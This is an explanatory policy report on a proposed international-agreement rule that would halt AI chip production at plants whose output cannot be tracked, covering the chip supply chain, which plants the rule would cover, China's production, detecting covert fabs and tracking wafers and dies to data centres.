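# Halting AI chip production at plants that cannot be tracked

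## What the rule says and how AI chips are made

AI chips are processors built mainly for training or running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs for data centres or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training the most capable models takes thousands of these chips, and only a few factories in the world can make them. Several proposals for an international agreement on AI rely on the small number of factories. Governments would track every new chip from the factory to the data centre so that they know who has enough chips to train a powerful model. Under one of the proposals, a plant whose output cannot be tracked would have to stop making AI chips until inspectors can track it.

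This provision, the halt rule, is paragraph 2 of Article VI in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published in November 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, studies the risks of advanced AI and argues for halting progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

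Under the rule, where tracking and monitoring of a facility is "not feasible or implemented", "production of AI chips will be halted". Production may continue once the agreement's technical body declares that acceptable measures are in place. The rule covers plants where no adequate tracking method exists and plants where a method exists but nobody has installed it. A government that keeps inspectors out therefore can't avoid a halt by arguing that tracking would have worked. The halt applies only to AI chips, so a factory that also makes phone processors could keep making those.

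Two bodies would run the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General, coordinates the monitoring and accepts or rejects the tracking measures at each plant. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, sets policy and the budget, appoints the Director-General and oversees the technical body. Each Council member holds a veto.

### Why the agreement depends on tracking

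The draft's central limits apply to training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The limits are measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal everywhere in the coalition. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval and would be monitored. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Scher and his co-authors would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the amount of computation instead.

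These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the prohibited level, and it was not the largest model of its time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, compares this proposal with three others that set the prohibition higher, at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

An inspector can find AI chips, work out how fast they calculate and watch how their owner uses them, but a training run leaves no trace from which an outsider could measure its FLOP. The draft therefore measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, which the draft sets at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

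The number 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but a well-managed training run keeps it busy only about half the time, so its useful speed is back to the 16-bit figure of roughly 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen hidden H100s would therefore perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP.

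By the same arithmetic, an owner of 1,600 hidden chips who could link them without losing speed would pass the prohibited level in about a week. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so 1,600 is fewer than one in ten thousand. A tracking system that lost one chip in a thousand would therefore be a poor one if the missing chips all ended up in the same place, even though most industries would consider that loss rate good.

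The halt rule applies to chips made after the agreement starts. For chips that already exist, each government would have 120 days to find its clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters monitored facilities, the search for hidden chips is needed only once, at the start. If a plant kept shipping untracked chips, the search would have to continue. They therefore treat a halt as the worst-case fallback, since governments can still stop production if inspectors cannot track the chips. They judge that this would be enough in terms of technical feasibility, but do not analyze legal, commercial or sovereignty questions.

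### From a design file to a data centre

Engineers at a design company first lay out an AI chip in software, with tens of billions of transistors and the wiring between them, and then send the finished layout to a manufacturer as a data file. Nvidia, the largest designer, owns no chip factories. At the design stage there are no physical chips to count, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

The manufacturer turns the file into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip, and an advanced processor needs dozens of them. An inspector could learn from a set of masks which design a plant can print, but not how many copies it has printed, because the plant reuses the set on many wafers.

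Next, a chip factory, called a fab, processes wafers, which are discs of silicon that measure 300 millimetres across in modern plants. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine then projects the pattern of a mask onto the film repeatedly, until a grid of identical copies covers the wafer. A chemical bath washes part of the film away, and other machines etch the silicon underneath, lay down new material or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The fab repeats these steps for each layer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light, from machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The full sequence takes months, and the wafers normally stay in the fab throughout.

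At the end, each rectangle in the grid is a die, the bare piece of silicon inside one chip. Dies for AI processors are unusually large, so a wafer holds several dozen of them, compared with hundreds of dies for phones.

Chips can first be counted at this stage. Once the fab has printed the grid, multiplying the number of wafers by the number of positions on each gives the maximum number of chips that can result. Technicians then touch every die with fine probes and record which ones work, which gives the number of good dies. A saw cuts the wafer into separate dies, each small enough to fit in a pocket, and these go to a packaging plant. That plant may belong to the owner of the fab or to another company, possibly in another country.

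Meanwhile, other fabs make the memory. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies linked by electrical connections that run vertically through the silicon. Ordinary memory elsewhere on the circuit board would deliver data too slowly to keep the processor busy.

The packaging plant places the processor die and several stacks of memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a carrier that fits a circuit board. This step produces a working AI chip. Someone who stole bare processor dies would still need the memory and a plant able to join the two, which is a good reason to watch packaging as closely as fabrication.

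Test engineers then power up the finished chips, sort them by performance and reject the failures. A server manufacturer mounts the rest in servers, often eight to each, and ships the servers to the data centre. Some products are much denser. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 chips in one rack, so a single rack exceeds the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

Under Article VI, chips are monitored from fabrication until they are installed in a declared facility. The article names the making of HBM and processor dies, testing, packaging and assembly, and leaves the exact list to an annex. A chip may change hands several times between the fab and the data centre, and the tracking proposals concentrate on these transfers. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a chain of custody in which firms document each transfer and each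 period of storage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry in which every state-of-the-art chip has a unique digital ID or a physical one added during production.

The halt rule applies plant by plant, but stopping one plant can disrupt others. If inspectors can follow wafers through a fab but cannot follow dies through the packaging plant that receives them, AI chip production stops at the packaging plant. The fab may keep running, but its dies cannot be packaged unless another packager with accepted tracking has room for them. An untracked memory plant would cause a similar problem by leaving packagers without the memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten mention only fabs when they restate the rule, which makes it sound narrower than the list in Article VI.

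### Export controls, caps and a full stop

Export controls, the familiar way of restricting AI chips, limit who may buy them. The United States has applied these controls to chips and chipmaking equipment for several years. A fab under export controls can run at full capacity as long as it sells to permitted customers, and it need not know where each chip ends up. The halt rule, by contrast, would close an untracked production line in the United States or China even if every chip were going to a customer both governments trust.

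The draft also contains export controls. Sales of AI chips between members of the agreement would normally be approved, with tracking, while sales to countries outside it would normally be refused. Another paragraph would let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips produced in a year, so that no member can build up a stock and then leave. This cap would also apply to plants with perfect tracking.

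A production moratorium would stop all new AI chips, tracked or not. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The notes to Article VI on the book's website list a moratorium as the fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling both prove infeasible. The halt rule is milder because a plant can escape it by making its output trackable, which also gives the plant's owner a commercial reason to help the inspectors.

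The most similar provision is in Article VII of the same draft, which covers the use of chips. If inspectors cannot be sure that installed chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off until inspectors can be sure. Under both provisions, when verification falls short, the burden falls on whoever wants to make or run AI chips.

### Where the rule comes from and what standing it has

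*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (July 2025), which predates the draft, lists shutting down specific fabs as an option, along with inspections and limits on output. Other states could confirm a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. The list attaches no condition to a shutdown, but the halt rule does, and this gives the plant a way to reopen.

Two drafts contain the rule in almost the same wording. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, assigns the work to an International Superintelligence Agency with a Technical Secretariat in place of the Coalition Technical Body. The agency's Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority. Both drafts set the same training limits, but the website version has no annual cap on production. The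 difference in voting could matter a good deal to an operator who wants to restart a plant, because a single government can block the technical body in MIRI's draft.

MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps the bodies and thresholds of the November draft but describes Article VI in stricter terms, saying production facilities would be monitored "or else shut down". Read literally, that would stop all production at a plant, including phone processors. MIRI calls the summary informal and very abbreviated, so the article's narrower wording is the better guide to what the rule requires.

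No government has adopted this text, which MIRI presents as an example of what an agreement could contain. In the website version, the writers admit they are "not well-versed in international law" and warn readers to treat many of the numbers as guesses. Scher and colleagues also published their report in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI in July 2026, but that version leaves out the appendices, which contain the draft articles. They concede in its abstract that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI says that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss, and outlines a gradual path in which the United States and China would begin by tracking AI hardware within their own borders.

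## Deciding which plants are covered and finding them

Before anyone can halt production, the parties need a list of plants, and the November draft does not settle most of it. Article VI covers plants "producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware", and Scher and colleagues leave the definition of these terms to an annex. The word "potentially" affects the list most, because it covers a fab that makes no AI chips today but could start next year. The list could include a handful of plants or several dozen, depending on the annex's test for whether a plant could make AI chips.

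### What counts as an AI chip

Scher and colleagues define AI chips as specialized circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". Their examples include GPUs, TPUs and neural processing units (NPUs), which run AI models efficiently. Almost every new phone processor contains both a GPU and an NPU. If these components count as AI chips under the annex, every maker of phone processors produces AI chips. If only the main purpose of the whole chip counts, phone processors are excluded, but a company could then present a powerful processor as a graphics or weather-simulation chip. The draft partly addresses this by also covering hardware that owners can effectively repurpose for AI.

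Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. The draft's limit for data centres avoids this problem by using the total computing capacity of a cluster, but a plant has no cluster to measure. The annex would need a separate measure, such as the number of H100-equivalents a plant could make in a year.

Article VI puts plants that make high-bandwidth memory under monitoring, but the halt rule stops only "production of AI chips", and a stack of memory is not an AI chip under the draft's own definition. A memory company whose output nobody tracks could argue that it may keep running. One sentence in the annex would settle this by saying that memory made for AI chips counts as part of their production. Factories that build chipmaking machines make no chips at all, and the draft controls them through their sales. Even between members, a transfer of equipment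 for making AI chips needs the consensus of the Executive Council.

### Four ways to choose the plants

The most familiar test is the process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. A smaller number indicates smaller transistors, though it no longer matches any dimension on the chip. The draft counts chips at 28 nanometres or finer as advanced. Manufacturers introduced that node around 2011 and still use it for car electronics and Wi-Fi chips. In the draft, this threshold mainly governs exports, because members could not sell advanced chips of any kind to outsiders without authorization. If the halt rule used the same threshold, it would cover many fabs that have never made a data-centre processor.

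A much finer limit would miss real AI chips. Google made its first TPU, in use from 2015, at 28 nanometres. By the draft's measure, that chip had about a twentieth of an H100's capacity, and it could run models but not train them. More importantly, Huawei's current AI processors come from a 7-nanometre-class process, so a 5-nanometre limit would leave out most of China's production. Since 2022, US export rules have set the limit for logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres, or at any process with three-dimensional transistors. An inspector can check a transistor's shape under a microscope, which makes it a better criterion than a process name chosen by the manufacturer.

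Computing performance is a more direct test. The draft uses a score called Total Processing Performance, which is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs 495 trillion such operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed but halves the bit length, which leaves the score unchanged.

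Designers can make chips that fall just below a threshold, however. After the United States adopted this score for its export limits in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers. The H20 scores 2,368, about 15 percent of an H100's score, but it has more and faster memory than the H100, which makes it good at running models. A plant that made only H20s would not be covered if the threshold were half an H100's score. The score also applies to finished chips, but negotiators have to decide whether to cover a plant before it has made any.

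Two other tests are based on the parts that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues say inspectors could recognize current AI chips by their large amounts of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices. The second test is based on advanced packaging, the leading version of which is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. A rule aimed at HBM and CoWoS would therefore affect few companies outside AI, while one aimed at advanced logic would also cover fabs that mostly make other chips.

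An HBM test would still miss some AI chips. The American company Cerebras builds wafer-sized processors that keep working data on the chip itself instead of in HBM. Gaming GPUs use cheaper memory and simpler packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis but warn that training methods that need less communication between chips could make them more useful for prohibited work. The test would also cover a few processors built for other purposes, such as those Fujitsu made for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

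No single test is good enough, but the tests fail in different cases, so an annex could combine them. It could list every plant that makes HBM or does advanced packaging, plus logic fabs with three-dimensional transistors, because those fabs could make AI dies. The annex would then need a performance test only for unusual products such as the Cerebras processor. The list would be longer than the one Scher and colleagues seem to have in mind when they call the supply chain narrow, but much shorter than a list of every fab at 28 nanometres or finer.

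### Fabs that also make phone processors

The most advanced logic fabs are the hardest plants to classify. By Epoch AI's measure of production, about 12 percent of advanced dies went to the four largest AI chip designers. The true share for AI is somewhat higher, because smaller designers also buy these dies. The rest went into phones, laptops, servers and other products. A fab can use the same machines to make phone processors and AI processors, with different masks and some adjustment of the process.

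On any plain reading, such a fab is always "potentially producing" AI chips. If a halt stopped only its AI wafers, inspectors would have to check that the remaining wafers carried phone processors. The inspectors would need access to the fab during the halt, possibly more than they had before.

Scher and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how easy this check would be. Their notes on Article VI call phone chips and AI chips "easily differentiated", but their discussion of earlier treaties says that chips are harder to monitor than missiles because a chip's appearance reveals little about what it can do. Both statements can be true at different stages of production. Anyone with some training can recognize a finished H100, with its stacks of memory around the processor, but an inspector looking at a wafer sees only a grid of rectangles.

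Die size helps inspectors recognise some AI chips. An H100 die covers 814 square millimetres and a typical phone processor about 100. But AMD builds its MI300X, a competitor of the H100, from eight processor dies that are each about the size of a phone processor, and joins them during packaging. An inspector who measured only the dies would take them for phone chips. The packaging plant is the first place where such designs are obvious, which is another argument for giving packaging plants the heaviest obligations and asking less of the fabs that supply them.

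### How many plants there are

Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips used in AI at about 90 percent in 2025. Newer sources are consistent with this but don't give an updated figure. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* attributes the vast majority of 3-nanometre capacity to the company. Epoch AI's data can't be used to check the 90 percent figure, because Epoch AI estimates logic wafer supply from TSMC's revenue and so leaves out other manufacturers. The data series also ends with the last quarter of 2025.

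The table's concentration figures for 2025 come from Scher and colleagues, and those for July 2026 come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column gives Epoch AI's estimates, and the 2024 sales figure comes from ASML.

| Stage | Companies | Concentration | Share used by the four largest AI chip designers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC, Samsung, Intel; SMIC in China, on an older process | TSMC about 90% (2025), "almost all" (July 2026) | About 12% |
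| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron; CXMT in China is developing it | Three producers (July 2026) | Over 90% by value |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC; smaller capacity at Intel, Samsung, ASE and Amkor | No rival to TSMC at comparable scale or yield (July 2026) | Over 90% |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Sole maker (July 2026); 44 machines sold in 2024 | Does not apply |

Companies are easier to count than plants, and an annex that named individual plants would need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants support the 5-nanometre processes on which TSMC made most AI chips in 2025, but that count is already going out of date. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors made in Arizona. Nvidia designed the generation after Blackwell for a 3-nanometre process, which TSMC runs at other plants.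 Samsung also won a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla in Texas.

Spending on AI chip components is also less concentrated at TSMC's fabs than is usually suggested. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of this spending over 2024 and 2025, while logic dies stayed near 13 or 14 percent. Total spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. A treaty that treated memory as a side issue would overlook the largest share of this spending.

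### China's domestic production

Scher and colleagues mention in a single sentence that China has an emerging supply chain that makes some notable AI chips. This supply chain deserves more attention because Chinese companies and the Chinese government are building it specifically to avoid the foreign suppliers in the table.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures Huawei's Ascend processors on its 7-nanometre-class process. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China because the Dutch government has not allowed it. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes the finest layers several times. This takes longer and ruins more dies, but it produces working AI chips. An inspector who looked only for EUV machines would miss the fabs where China makes most of its own AI processors.

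Outsiders disagree on how many AI chips Huawei makes. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 of that model in 2025, well above Kessler's maximum. The 2026 figure is a plan, so it can't establish how many chips the fabs delivered.

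Even the lower number is large by the draft's standards. A 910C has about 0.8 of the capacity of an H100, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s. One percent of that, or 1,600 H100-equivalents, could pass the prohibited training level in about a week. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, but they count chips by owner, regardless of where the chips were made.

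Some of the dies in Huawei's chips came from Taiwan. In 2024, analysts took apart an Ascend processor and found a die made by TSMC, which had believed it was supplying another customer. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies this way. Estimates of Chinese production based on finished Ascend chips therefore overstate what SMIC could make at the time.

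Several more plants have links to Huawei. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, warned its members in 2023 that Huawei had acquired at least two fabs and was building at least three others, some under other companies' names. In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three new production sites in Shenzhen that it linked to Huawei. These plants matter at least as much for an annex as SMIC's do, because a list organized by company name could miss them.

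Memory is probably the tightest limit on China's output of AI chips. The United States barred exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. CXMT, the leading Chinese maker of ordinary working memory, has been developing HBM, and Huawei announced in September 2025 that its 2026 chips would use HBM it had designed itself. If these efforts succeed, there will be more than three HBM producers.

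Chinese EUV lithography is further behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year. The machine generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Including China makes the supply chain less narrow, but it adds only a few companies at each stage, and the total is still small enough for an inspectorate to cover. Pressure on TSMC or ASML can slow China's own production but cannot stop it, so the halt rule would depend on China declaring its plants and on other governments believing the declaration.

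### Looking for buildings, power and water

A government that wanted untracked chips could build a fab and leave it off the list. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today for frontier AI chips, because the fab would be too large and complex to hide. They expect hiding a fab to become easier if the amount of computing that counts as dangerous falls. Even then, they argue, a covert fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre its chips were meant for.

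The draft's low limits make this less reassuring. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and half of them work, a secret plant would need only 54 wafers to make 1,600 processors. TSMC's largest sites each process more than 100,000 wafers a month, so one of these sites processes 54 wafers in less than half an hour. A plant that didn't have to make a profit could also accept far more defects than TSMC would. But it would still need at least one of almost every machine that a large fab uses, as well as HBM and a way to package the chips.

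Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests three ways to detect an undeclared fab. Governments could use satellites and other national means to look for construction, monitor the sales of companies that supply fabs, and send inspectors to suspicious sites at short notice.

Satellites work well for finding large commercial fabs, which take years to build and need a very large hall, gas tanks, a water treatment works and a substation. Even a newspaper can follow the construction, as the images of the Shenzhen sites show. But the images do not reveal what a plant will make, because a fab for car chips looks much the same from above as one for AI processors.

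The best measurements are for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for them. It found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment, while fabs have other distinguishing features, so the 10-megawatt limit may not apply to fabs. But small fabs would probably be hard to find for the same reason as small data centres, because below a certain size a building's equipment looks like that of its neighbours.

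Electricity use has a similar weakness. A large fab draws around 100 megawatts day and night, which a grid operator would notice. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and factories with continuous processes also have constant loads. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A small line's electricity use could look like that of an ordinary factory. Water use can also help identify a large fab, which takes millions of litres a day, but not a small line, which uses less.

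*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a government might hide a data centre from these methods by building underground, pumping the heat into a lake or placing the site inside a power station. The owner of a secret fab could try the same tricks, although vibration and dust make some locations unsuitable for chipmaking.

### Following machines and materials

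Machines are harder to disguise than buildings. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024. Each one fills about 40 freight containers when shipped and later needs spare parts and specialist engineers. ASML knows where every machine is, so a secret fab using them would need the company's help or a very elaborate deception.

The older deep ultraviolet machines are a bigger gap. ASML sold 374 non-EUV lithography machines in 2024, many more are already in use, and there is a second-hand market. SMIC has shown that a plant can make AI processors with such machines. According to Reuters, the builders of the Chinese EUV prototype also bought parts of older ASML machines second-hand. Supplier records would have to cover resale, repair and spare parts as well as new machines, and they would still miss equipment that a country builds for itself.

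Some evidence suggests that sales records reveal more than a search for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 78 percent of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, accounted for only 15 percent of the chips, although the cataloguers looked only for large sites. Most of these owners were not hiding anything, so the success rate against a government that falsified its records would be lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours following chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow.

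The 2015 Iran nuclear deal offers a stricter model. It required Iran to get approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. Baker describes this procurement channel as the only new monitoring mechanism in the deal. If chipmaking equipment had a similar channel, any purchase outside it would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what the buyer wanted the machine for.

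Wafers and chemicals are less useful for finding small plants. Fabs worldwide use millions of 300-millimetre wafers a month, and 54 could be taken from a legitimate fab's stock and written off as breakage. The light-sensitive films for EUV lithography are better to track because few companies make them and few fabs buy them, but a plant with older machines would not need them. Wasil and colleagues also list bank records and customs data, but note that shell companies can get around bank records and local manufacture can get around customs data.

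### People who know

An advanced fab needs hundreds of experienced engineers, and few people can develop a new process. When these people change employers, others in the industry notice. Liang Mong-song, who had worked on advanced processes at TSMC and Samsung, joined SMIC in 2017 and led its development of newer nodes. From moves like his, an intelligence agency can infer that a company is trying to develop more advanced processes, but not where it will build the fab. Governments can also hide these moves. Reuters reported that some recruits to the Shenzhen EUV project worked under false names.

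Insiders could report a secret plant. Wasil and colleagues cite the precedent of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. In one case involving the brokerage Merrill Lynch, three people shared $83 million. The programme shows that money brings out evidence of corporate fraud where courts protect informants. But an engineer at a secret state plant would risk prison or worse, and the government could keep the workforce small and cut off from outsiders. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews with employees, which would let them talk without having to make contact first.

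The nuclear record supports putting effort into human and technical intelligence. Baker examined the four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's normal procedures did not lead it to the sites in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely through tips from national intelligence services. In Iraq, it was using exceptional powers that the Security Council had granted after the 1991 Gulf War.

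Once the agency was suspicious, asking simple questions sometimes helped. Syria said that some material at a suspected site was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. Inspectors might expose a false explanation for a chip plant in the same way, because suppliers would have records of its purchases. Baker's cases are limited as evidence because almost all of them involve countries that had not accepted the IAEA's stronger inspection rules, and because nobody can count the secret sites that remain undiscovered. Nuclear inspectors also had an advantage, since uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that they can collect some distance away. Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI.

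### Small plants and hidden lines

The most difficult case is probably a few extra machines inside a known plant. A declared fab for car chips already has the clean rooms, power supply, chemicals and engineers that a secret line would need. Satellites would show nothing new, the electricity bill would rise only slightly, and deliveries of wafers would look normal. Baker proposes comparing the building's layout with its declared plans, searching for undeclared machines and monitoring what enters and leaves, all of which require access to the site.

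Packaging is another weak spot. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on nobody matching TSMC's packaging in scale or yield, but a secret plant that needed 1,600 chips would not have to match either. Ordinary packaging plants are common, and a small advanced line inside one would be hard to detect from outside. HBM supply would limit such a line more than the building would, because three companies still make nearly all HBM and could account for their customers.

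For anything smaller than a commercial fab, outside observation can at best raise a suspicion, which only a visit can confirm or rule out. That visit may not happen, because Article III of the draft gives the Executive Council the power to approve challenge inspections, and the United States or China could veto an inspection of a suspected plant on its own territory.

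## Tracking what a plant produces

Chip factories already track their wafers closely for commercial reasons. A finished wafer of advanced processors sells for more than $10,000, and when dies fail, engineers need to know which of several hundred machines caused the fault. So most of the records inspectors would want already exist in some form. But the plant writes these records itself, and a government that wanted to make chips secretly could order it to falsify them. Inspectors would need a second source for each record, preferably one outside the plant's control. No treaty has put inspectors inside a chip factory, so the case that they could track production there rests on manufacturing practice, proposals and nuclear precedents.

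### From the design to the wafer

Tracking would start with a register of chip designs. Before production, the designer would show the layout file to inspectors, who would keep a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. They would then decide whether the design is an AI chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists plant inspections as a way to confirm that a plant makes only authorised designs.

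Companies outside the plant could help with this check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes working with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which sell chip-design software, and with manufacturers such as TSMC, whose customers need a design kit specific to the plant. The register would be wrong if a designer described an AI processor as something else. Independent engineers can discover the false description by taking finished chips apart, but by then the plant may have been shipping them for months.

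Inspectors could use the masks to trace wafers to a design. Each mask carries an identifier, which the lithography machine reads when it loads the mask, and the fab's log records which wafers the machine exposed with it. Inspectors could compare this log with the register of designs, and the company that services the machine could give them a separate count of exposures. The identifier does not prove what pattern is on the mask, so inspectors would also have to watch technicians compare some masks with the registered layout.

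The next record is the number of wafers that enter production. Blank wafers come from a small group of suppliers, so inspectors could compare the plant's count with the suppliers' deliveries. Baker also suggests putting instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supply to measure production directly. The count is most likely to miss the wafers that engineers use to test and adjust the machines. A large plant uses many of these and never sells them, so an ordinary count of products would leave them out. Inspectors would have to count every wafer that enters, whatever its stated purpose.

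Wafers travel through the fab in lots of up to 25, in a closed plastic carrier that an overhead rail moves from machine to machine. The factory's control software records where each lot is, which machines have processed it and when. An inspector could choose a lot at random, go to its recorded location and count the wafers. An operator could leave a lot out of the software, but each machine also keeps its own log, so the operator would have to falsify the log of every machine the lot passed through. Baker notes a similar effect in nuclear inspections, where detailed reporting forces a cheating state to tell more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove.

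### From the wafer to the data centre

The probe test on a finished wafer produces a map of the working dies. At this stage manufacturers can also write a permanent identifier into each die by blowing microscopic fuses. The blogger nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, explains that this code typically contains the production lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read the code through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip, and so trace a chip in a data centre back to its position on a specific wafer. Because a blown fuse can't be restored, anyone who wanted to change the code to a chosen value would have to open the package and rebuild part of the circuit, which would be very slow for thousands of chips and would probably leave traces.

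The identifiers are useful only if someone has a complete list of them. nacicankaya infers that TSMC keeps such a list, but the company has not confirmed it. Under the proposal, TSMC would publish a fingerprint of the list each time it adds a batch. Outsiders could not read any identifiers from the fingerprint, but if an employee later deleted some chips from the list, the list would no longer match the fingerprint. Web browsers already use the same technique to check the security certificates of websites. The fingerprint protects only against later changes, because a chip that nobody entered would be missing from both the list and the fingerprint.

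Scrap records are probably the most tempting to falsify, since an operator can take a good wafer off the books by recording it as broken. In the draft, Scher and colleagues would have owners treat AI chips that break after installation as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. The same approach would suit a fab, which would keep every broken wafer and rejected die in a sealed store until inspectors had counted them, tested a sample and watched the plant destroy the rest. The sample test matters because a die that fails the manufacturer's standard may still be good enough for someone who can't buy a better one.

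The good dies would then travel to the packaging plant in a container with a numbered seal. A seal shows only that nobody opened the container after it was closed, so inspectors would also need to see the fab pack it. For the journey, Baker suggests video surveillance and GPS devices on the vehicles. Staff at the packaging plant would open the container in front of a camera and compare the contents with the wafer maps. The draft requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for any transfer of AI chips, but it doesn't specify whether a bare die counts as a chip. A fab that ships every day would need a standing schedule of approved deliveries.

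Inspectors at the packaging plant can compare two supply chains. The memory companies record how many stacks of HBM they send, and the packager records how many it mounts beside processors, scraps or keeps in stock. The packager also gives each finished chip a serial number and links it to the identifier in the die. If the packager assembled chips without declaring them, both of its records would be wrong, but it would have used more memory than its declared output required.

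A server manufacturer installs the chips, and the data centre's owner adds them to the register that the draft requires governments to update every 90 days. Baker describes a check of this register in which inspectors pick identifiers at random and the operator has to produce those chips. If one chip in 100 were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 40 of a site's 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need to check more than 7,000 for the same chance.

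Smugglers have mostly obtained AI chips after the chips left the factory. nacicankaya reports that in December 2025 US authorities shut down a network that had used false shipping documents and shell companies to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China. At the draft's price of about $31,000 for an H100, that is roughly 5,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a wide range that reflects how poor the records are. Counting chips better inside fabs would achieve little if they kept disappearing on the way to the data centre.

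Chips that report their own location could help, but buyers may not trust them. While Washington was considering such tracking, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged security concerns about its H20 chip, according to The Decoder's *US considers tracking AI chips*. Nvidia denied that its hardware contained any backdoors.

### How many wafers a violation takes

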